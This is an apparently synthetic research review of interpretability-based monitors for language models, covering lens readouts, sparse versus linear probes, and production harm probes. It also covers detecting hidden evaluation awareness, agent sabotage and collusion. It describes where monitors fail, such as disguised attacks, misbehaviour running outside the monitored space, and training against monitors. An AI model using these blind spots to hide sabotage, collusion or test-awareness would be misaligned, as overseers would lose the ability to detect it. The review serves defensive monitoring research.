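The Jacobian lens is a practical way to look for directions with large effects. It scores words by how a direction affects the model's later output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows strongly and coherently through the later layers. This property is related to fan-out, although a direction could have such an effect through a few strong connections.

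An experiment from November 2026 suggests that directions with large effects can still make poor monitors. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a model recognises that someone is testing it but doesn't mention this in its reasoning. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, while keeping the belief out of its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each prompt, and it depended heavily on what the model believed about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of answers when the prompt said this was an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said it wasn't.

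Donnelly and colleagues computed one direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that described an evaluation and prompts that described ordinary use. Pushing the model's activations along this direction raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. Pushing them the other way lowered the rate on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, from 14.8% to 0.9%. But when they used the same direction as a probe just before the model began to reason, its median AUC across four benchmarks was 0.485, no better than guessing. A direction trained on examples of the original model mentioning that it was being tested reached 0.661.

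The direction that steered best was therefore not the best one to read. This is only moderate evidence against choosing monitors by their effect on behaviour. The steering changed six layers at once, by about a tenth of the activations' length at each, and may have pushed the model into states it seldom enters otherwise. A direction can have a large effect when steered even if the model normally makes little use of it. Donnelly and colleagues also didn't measure how many later features read each direction.

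### Sparse features against ordinary probes

If hubs are SAE features, a monitor on hubs has to compete with ordinary probes, which read the whole activation vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. The study used activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, because ordinary probes did best at that layer.

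Their sparse probes used only 16 or 128 features out of thousands. They chose the features with the largest difference in average activation between the two classes:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} z_{ji}\right|$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on text $j$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the property. The rule doesn't use connectivity. If the two invented features in the table above both had an activation of 1 whenever they were active, the rule would give them almost the same score, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for one and 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.599 for the other. It doesn't single out features that cause few false alarms, although the probe can still learn to give them more weight.

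To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a developer would gain by adding sparse probes to five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Sparse probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

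In one of those cases, a single feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers changed the language. It was inactive on the French translation of the phrase. The feature responded mainly to one way of expressing the concept, although it had appeared to represent the concept itself.

When Kantamneni and colleagues had sparse probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of only at the last token, the sparse probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. Much of this advantage came from comparing them with ordinary probes that still read only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

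In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test requests used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. They also used layer 20, where probing was most reliable.

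Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on new examples of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, which suggests the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

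Smith and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to find, or it may have no such concept, in which case the linear probe works by combining many others. Either would be a problem for a monitor that reads from hubs, because ranking features by fan-out can't recover a concept missing from the dictionary, and no single hub will contain a signal spread over many concepts. Missing concepts could be common. In a synthetic test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations.

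SAE features are more useful to developers who don't know in advance what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, a difference that a probe could have relied on. Developers exploring this way need to shorten the list of features, since even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations. They could rank features by fan-out or use Anthropic's SAE trained on averaged activations. A language model rated that SAE's descriptions better 77% of the time, but they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features.

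### Monitors in production

Google and Anthropic have both built activation probes to protect public chatbots, and both companies' published designs read whole activation vectors instead of selecting features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a single layer from the middle of the model, and most of the work went into combining readings from different tokens.

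A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. This fails when a harmful request is a small part of a long prompt. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 score 9 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. Kramár and colleagues therefore take averages within a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe has learned to treat as relevant, and use the highest average, which would be 9 in this example.

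| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The sliding-window probe's weighted error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its error rates are also why probes seldom act alone. The probe gave false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks, so if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues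 let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model, which gave a lower error than either method alone. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads every layer of the model, joined into one long vector. On about 7,000 attempts by people paid to break the safeguards, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe when it used all the layers. It consistently did worse with fewer layers.

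This is the most direct evidence here on whether to read from one place or many, and it favours many. Hubs could still be useful, since Cunningham and colleagues varied the number of layers and not the kind of feature. But reading from fewer places would save a developer little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

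The probe also has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token doesn't trigger an alarm. They give most weight to the positions where the probe's scores for harm are highest. Otherwise, training would push the probe to label the harmless opening of a conversation as harmful because of what came later.

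In the final system, the probe sends suspicious conversations to a separate language-model classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have blocked 0.05%. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them was more useful than combining two external classifiers.

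Both companies' probes look for harmful content. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes to the model's own behavior, specifically sabotage by AI agents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe detected more sabotage than every text-reading monitor tested on the same steps of the agents' work, including recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But if one step in 1,000 were sabotage, at most 9% of alarms at that false-alarm rate would be correct.

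### The Jacobian lens as a detector

The J-lens can be used to build a monitor without labelled examples. Apart from the final rescaling, its score for a word is $v_i^\top h$, which has the same form as a linear probe, but its weights come from the model's own connections to its output. If directions with wide effects make better monitors, the lens should perform well compared with probes that ignore those effects.

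Donnelly and colleagues tested this on their model with the § symbol. They tried 22 ways of scoring the words in the lens's readout, such as subtracting the score for words about ordinary use from the score for words about evaluation, and averaged each over layers 24 to 58. They also tried ten linear probes, choosing the layer for each on separate data, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason.

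| Benchmark | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens did slightly better, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable. The figures are somewhat inflated because each column shows the best of many versions, and another lens readout had a median of only 0.531. BBH is also a poor test, since its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians for the same three versions are 0.657, 0.527 and 0.562.

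There are two reasons to expect any method to score low on this test. The extra training may have changed the model's activations, so directions from the original model may no longer fit well. The model might also recognise the test only later, while reasoning. But a developer who relied on the lens to detect a model's unstated awareness of being tested would face similar problems after every round of training.

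Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, had better results with agents that secretly work together. Four agents shared a task, and in some runs two of them had private instructions to work against it. Just before the agents replied, the lens's readout contained a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents, and for 33 of the same 100 when they had honest instructions.

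Those rates are close to the invented hub's. If one agent in 1,000 were colluding, about 0.3% of alarms based on these words would be correct. Words for remorse were more selective on their own, appearing in 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones, but fewer than 2% of alarms based on them would be correct.

Molinari and Bettineschi therefore look for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. If $z_{i,c}$ is the share of agent $i$'s J-space component that concept $c$ makes up, the overlap between agents $i$ and $j$ is

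$$g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}$$

The method subtracts the average overlap between these two agents and the others, sets negative results to zero, and combines the rest over concepts, layers and turns. The highest-scoring pair determines how suspicious the run looks. The table averages results over four open models and compares this method with probes trained on labelled examples of collusion and with a score based on a fixed list of related words.

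| Type of scenario | Shared concepts | Word list | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.921 | 0.745 | 0.993 |
| Hidden signals in a card game | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.519 | 0.652 | 0.729 |

The method nearly matched trained probes in the card game and came fairly close on the main set, without any labels. It failed when agents had different roles, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts that the others lack. It also had only one reading per agent in that scenario, compared with at least three in the others. A trained probe is the better choice for a known kind of collusion, but the lens is more attractive for kinds that nobody anticipated, since there are no examples to train a probe on.

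The running cost depends on how much of the vocabulary the monitor covers. Take a model with 27 billion parameters, a residual stream of 5,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. It performs about 54 billion operations per token, at roughly two per parameter. A full lens readout at one layer needs

$$2 \times 5{,}000^2 + 2 \times 5{,}000 \times 150{,}000 \approx 1.55 \text{ billion}$$

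operations, or about 3% of the model's own computation, so reading 20 layers would add 57%. A developer can instead compute the vectors $v_i$ for 100 chosen words in advance. Scoring those at 20 layers takes 20 million operations per token, or 0.04%. The short list produces raw scores instead of probabilities, so its thresholds have to be set on ordinary traffic, and it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to include.

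### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares monitors on high-fan-out features with monitors on otherwise similar low-fan-out features. Zheng and colleagues come closest. In a test based on 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer, their probes on correlations were up to 9.73% more accurate than methods based on activations. But those probes didn't single out hubs. The activation probes also used only the last token, while the correlations summarised all tokens, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of difference can create a misleading advantage.

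A proper comparison would start with all the features in one layer and measure each one's fan-out by ablating it only on tokens where it is active. Researchers would then match each high-fan-out feature with a low-fan-out feature that is active as often and as strongly. Without this matching, a hub might do worse because it is active on more harmless text. Researchers would train probes on equal numbers of features from each group, and train an ordinary probe on the full activation vector to show how much each group misses.

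The test should cover both what a request contains and what the model does next, because the argument for reading influential directions is mainly about the model's behavior. It should also include kinds of attack absent from the training data. If features with high fan-out have an advantage, it may be that they represent a concept in a form that many parts of the model can use, and so keep working when the wording changes. They would have to avoid failing as the "living room" feature did in French.

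Results should include the share of harmful cases caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Measuring this requires a lot of harmless data. The test sets of Kantamneni and colleagues had 1,945 examples on average. If half were harmless, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm, far too few to compare two monitors. With 100,000 harmless examples, it would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%.

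An easier first step would be to reuse the 113 existing tasks. Researchers could calculate the fan-out of the features that the sparse probes selected and check whether fan-out predicts how much accuracy each feature loses on unfamiliar text.

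## Whether computation can go around a hub

Blocking a hub doesn't stop a behaviour if the information that produces the behaviour can reach the output by another route. A monitor on the hub could also miss information that takes another route. Graph theory gives the exact number of features a developer would have to block to close every route, and ablation experiments give some idea of how large that number is in real models.

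### The smallest set that closes every route

Let $s$ be a cause, such as a request for a poison recipe, and let $t$ be a behaviour, such as writing the recipe. A cut is a set of other nodes whose removal leaves no path from $s$ to $t$. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that if no edge runs straight from $s$ to $t$, then

$$\min_{\text{cuts } C} |C| = \max\,\{\text{number of paths from } s \text{ to } t \text{ that share no other node}\}$$

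If three paths from $s$ to $t$ share no nodes except $s$ and $t$, removing a node can break only one of them, so a cut needs at least three nodes. It is harder to prove that if the graph has no set of four such paths, some set of three nodes is always enough.

Suppose the request activates only feature $M$, which recognises poisons. $M$ activates $H$, a chemistry hub with 100 targets, and $K$, a feature for lethal doses with one target. Either can lead to the recipe. Every path runs through $M$, so removing $M$ alone would block them all, although it has only two targets. Removing $H$ would leave the path through $K$ open and disturb the 99 other features that $H$ feeds.

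If $K$ also reads the request directly, the paths $s \to M \to H \to t$ and $s \to K \to t$ have no feature in common, so the developer has to remove at least two features, such as $M$ and $K$. The residual stream makes shortcuts like this common in transformers. If 50 features each read the request directly and contribute directly to the answer, every cut has at least 50 features. Single-feature cuts should therefore be rare.

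The residual stream as a whole is a perfect cut, because layers after a given point receive information only through the residual stream vectors at that point, taken over all token positions. Blocking all these vectors would erase all the information they carry, so this cut is useless for control. But it helps probes on whole activation vectors, because information that bypasses one feature must still be somewhere in those vectors.

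The theorem counts every path, however weak, and a raw feature graph contains an enormous number of paths that carry almost nothing. A weighted version gives each node a capacity, but it assumes that each piece of information leaves a node along only one connection, whereas a feature can send the same information to all its targets. Researchers therefore need ablations to find out which routes matter.

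Parallel routes are a bigger problem for control than for monitoring. If harmful requests always activate both $H$ and $K$, a monitor can read either one, but a developer who wants to prevent the recipe has to block both. A monitor needs to read a feature on every route only if the model uses different routes on different occasions.

### Combined ablations in Geneformer

Researchers can look for substitutes by removing features separately and then together. The table shows what would happen to a later feature with a normal activation of 1, depending on how it uses two earlier features, $A$ and $B$.

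| Use of $A$ and $B$ | Loss without $A$ | Loss without $B$ | Loss without both | Combined loss ÷ sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| Their contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ratio is above 1 when two components can substitute for each other, because the damage appears only when both are removed. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B fit this pattern, because zeroing any three of them did little harm.

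In Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that the combined effect of ablating features from the same biological pathway was 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triplets. If ablating each feature alone had an effect of 1, ablating two together would have an effect of about 1.5, and ablating three about 1.8. The triplet test covered eight triplets and 5,000 cases in which an ablation significantly affected a later feature. The combined effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 cases, about equal to it in 290 and larger in 7.

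Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no gates that require several features at once. The ratios in the table support nearly the opposite conclusion. A gate that needs all its inputs gives a ratio of 0.5 for a pair and 0.33 for a triplet, and Geneformer's ratios lie between those values and 1, the ratio when effects simply add. Ratios below 1 can also arise because an activation can't fall below zero, so two ablations that each reduce a feature's activation to nearly zero can't have twice the effect together.

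Shared biological information doesn't seem to explain the low ratios either. One triplet combined features for DNA damage and cell division, and its ratio was 0.56, no higher than the average for triplets from a single pathway. The features' effects clearly overlap, but only 7 of 5,000 cases were above the sum, so there is little sign that features in a triplet can replace one another. They could still have substitutes outside the triplet, and hubs remain untested.

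### Name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested whether GPT-2 small can work around removed features, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. A sparse autoencoder trained on layer 9 at the last token had at least one feature for each of the 16 names in the sentences. On average, the right name's logit was about 3.7 higher than the other name's. Removing a name's feature lowered this gap by 0.67 when that name was the answer and hardly affected other sentences. Removing 15 name features at once lowered the average gap from 3.71 to 3.33 and left 98.4% of answers correct.

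Munigety infers that the network has redundant pathways for the task. The combined ablation is weak evidence for this, because a feature for Tom is irrelevant to a sentence about Mary. With 15 features for 16 names, most sentences probably lost only one or two relevant features. Accuracy fell to 98.4% after the first removal and did not fall further.

The single ablations are better evidence. Removing the feature for the correct name left more than 80% of the model's preference for that name, so most of the signal must take other routes. It could pass through other features in the same layer, or through an attention head in layer 10 that copies the name from earlier in the sentence. A stricter test would remove every feature that responds to Mary and also block the later heads.

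These features were still easy to read. Munigety tested ten of them as monitors, and each perfectly separated sentences in which its name was the answer from sentences that didn't contain the name (an AUC of 1.00). This is an easy test, but the result also held after a change in sentence structure that cut the average effect of removing a feature from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A monitor can therefore work well on a feature that the model mostly bypasses.

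### Repair by later layers

Some alternative pathways become active only after an ablation. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, and other heads that normally contributed little took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole attention layers in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

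The size of the repair is the difference between two measurements:

$$\text{repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

The direct effect of an ablation is the damage it would do if all the later layers behaved as before, and the total effect is the damage when they can respond. If removing a head directly lowers the right answer's logit by 2, but the logit ends up only 0.5 lower, later layers have restored 1.5.

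Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that repair occurs in models of several families and sizes, but is incomplete and varies widely between prompts. Some of the repair comes from the model's final rescaling step. Removing one contribution shortens the residual stream vector, so rescaling enlarges what remains. An ablation can therefore understate how much a part normally contributes, and a graph of the intact model can miss routes that become important after an intervention.

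In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word. Removing these features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE). They also used the logit lens to check whether the word was still visible in the same layer after the removal, and counted it as recovered if its rank number had at most doubled. With LlamaScope SAEs, 96 to 98% of words recovered, compared with 62 to 71% with GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models.

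This test shows that other content in the layer can preserve a word, but not that later layers repair the loss. The full comparison used LlamaScope only on two 8-billion-parameter models outside the Gemma family, so differences between the models could explain the gap. Cho and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by trying two types of SAE on the same model, Gemma-3-1B. Recovery was 91% with one and 68% with the other, so whether a feature seems replaceable depends partly on the SAE. If an SAE splits a word among several features, each may look dispensable.

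The effect of removing a feature also depended on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope features, removals in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score about 13 times as much as removals in the first quarter. Later layers may have compensated for the early removals, since more of the model runs after them. But early features mostly represent the word the model is reading, whereas late ones help choose the word it will write, so early removals would probably matter less even without compensation.

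### Features that agent memory depends on

Small groups of features can strongly affect a model's output. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied mem0, software that lets a chatbot remember facts between conversations. It uses a language model to extract facts (write), to decide whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts (manage), and to answer questions from them (read). For each step, they drew attribution graphs in four Qwen3 models and ranked features by how often they recurred across prompts. They then zeroed the top ten features on new prompts and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred token changed. The table shows the difference between this change and the change from zeroing ten random active features in the same layers.

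| Model size (parameters) | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 4 billion | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 14 billion | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the computation for the writing step had almost no way around ten features, and removing 100 had little more effect than removing ten. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference for writing rose from 0.35 with ten features removed to 0.43 with 50 removed. The larger model apparently spreads the writing step over more features, so a developer would have to block more of them.

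Mao and colleagues call a cluster of late features that both writing and reading use a hub. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from the same layer. Here "hub" means that the features recur often and many steps share them, not that they have high fan-out. Their fan-out is probably small because only one or two layers come after them, which also leaves the model little opportunity to compensate for their removal.

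An intervention that affects one token may not affect the whole task. When Mao and colleagues zeroed the main writing and reading features throughout the process, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall of facts fell from 90% to 24%. But recall fell only from 84% to 79% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and rose from 92% to 97% in the largest. The 4-billion-parameter model may have recorded the same facts in other words. Its results were also erratic, since multiplying the features by five cut recall to 22% but multiplying them by ten left it at 87%.

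### Tasks that survive without the J-space

Researchers can test whether computation can go around many widely read directions at once by removing the J-space. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token from the residual stream across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten words the model was most likely to write next, so that a failure wouldn't just mean the model couldn't say the answer.

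This was tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 tasks. Even when applied to the widest band of layers, the intervention hardly changed the model's scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, open trivia questions, a simple cipher and sonnets all fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

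Performance on math word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Written steps provide another route for the computation, because the model can read an intermediate result back from the text instead of holding it in the J-space.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, the same test on which Zheng and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5 to chance accuracy by zeroing its hub neurons. Widely read representations evidently aren't always necessary for this kind of task. However, the models and the ablations differ. Sonnet also typically has about 25 J-lens vectors active at once, so the tasks it could still do may have relied on some of the vectors that weren't ablated.

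One piece of information can also reach different behaviours by different routes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vector for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages. Information about the language had to pass through the J-space to affect answers to questions about it, but could affect the continuation by another route. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every case, so its presence didn't indicate which route the model was using.

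In another test, a monitor on the J-space would have entirely missed the information the model used to break lines. When the model continued text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

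Probes can read some of what bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for four properties, including the programming language of some code and the tense of a sentence, and removed each probe's J-space component. Text that actually had the property still shifted the probes' readings by three to six standard deviations. The tense probe shifted by six on past-tense sentences, even though the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. By contrast, when they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the lens but the probe's reading hardly changed. The probe is therefore the better choice for a monitor that has to detect what a text is rather than what the model is thinking about.

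Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might become automatic and run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does. They give no example, and when they audited models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, the lens did show signs of the misbehaviour. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable.

### Cuts made of several features

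Holding a small set of directions fixed can block most of the paths that one piece of information takes through a model. On two-step questions, swaps outside the J-space mostly stopped working once Gurnee and colleagues held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. Without that restriction, later layers had apparently worked out the new concept from the altered part and written it into the J-space. The researchers fixed at most 26 directions per concept, but they had to know the concept in advance to choose them, and another concept would need a different set.

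The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B also form a cut, but it blocks nearly everything the model does. A developer needs a set of features that blocks every route to one behaviour and leaves the rest of the model working. Features with few connections could be the best choices for such a set, as $M$ was in the poison example.

Finding the set is difficult because ablating features one at a time can make every member look unimportant. Testing all groups of four among 100 candidates would take about 3.9 million combined ablations. It would be more practical to compute the smallest cut in a pruned attribution graph, remove those features together, and check whether the behaviour returns by another route. If it did, a graph of the altered model could show which features to add to the set.

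The set would also have to work when users word the request differently, since other wordings activate other features. Researchers could find such a set for each of 100 wordings and count the distinct features across all the sets. If the count levelled off at a few dozen, the developer could block or monitor all of those features. If it kept rising with every new wording, there would always be a route around the features already found.
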